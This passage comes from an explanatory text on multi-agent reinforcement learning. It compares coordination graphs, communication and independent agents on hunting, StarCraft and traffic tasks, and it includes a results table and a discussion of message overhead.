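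When the researchers removed the connections between agents, success fell to the level of independent agents. But this also stopped the agents from sharing their numbers, so it doesn't show that the benefit comes from modeling relations between actions. A comparison with an ordinary network that receives all six numbers would separate the two explanations. The method also achieved the highest final return on six simulated movement and communication tasks, but several of its competitors had to act without exchanging anything.

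### Communicating or acting alone

Communication helps most when one agent knows something that another needs. Böhmer and colleagues tested this with a second hunting task, in which a single agent can catch a prey. At every step, a coin flip sets the reward for a catch to 1 or −1, and only an agent near a marker in one corner can see the result. Agents that act alone have to find the marker and drive the prey toward it. With a coordination graph, one agent can watch the marker and send messages telling the others when to catch the prey. The complete graph came close to the best possible return, and even the line, ring and star graphs beat all methods in which agents act alone.

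Li and colleagues compared two ways of using the same kind of attention graph. In one, the agents exchange information through the graph whenever they act. In the other, the graph only helps estimate values during training, and each agent then acts on its own observations.

| Task | Graph used in acting | Graph used only in training | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 against 9 | 72% | 87% | 65% |
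| StarCraft, 3 against 5 | 96% | 99% | 94% |
| StarCraft, 6 against 8 | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic, easy | 98.1% | 95.6% | 90.2% |
| Traffic, medium | 80.5% | 90.8% | 81.3% |
| Traffic, hard | 22.8% | 82.2% | 69.4% |

Agents can ignore what they receive, so communication can't make the best possible policy worse. The poor result on the hard traffic task must come from learning, which is harder when each policy depends on information from many cars. A graph can therefore be useful during training even if the agents later act alone.

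Agents that act alone also avoid communication delays and can keep working when a connection fails. The length of the delay depends on the method. On a complete graph of eight agents, every round of max-plus takes 56 messages, and a decision needs several rounds. With an action dependency graph, each agent announces its action only once, but in a ring the agents must choose one after another. Action-graph policies let all agents choose at the same time, after exchanging information about every available action.

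This overhead may be small for power grids, warehouses and other systems that already have a central controller. Böhmer and colleagues point out that designers often make agents act alone only because the joint action space is too large, even though the task would allow the agents to communicate.
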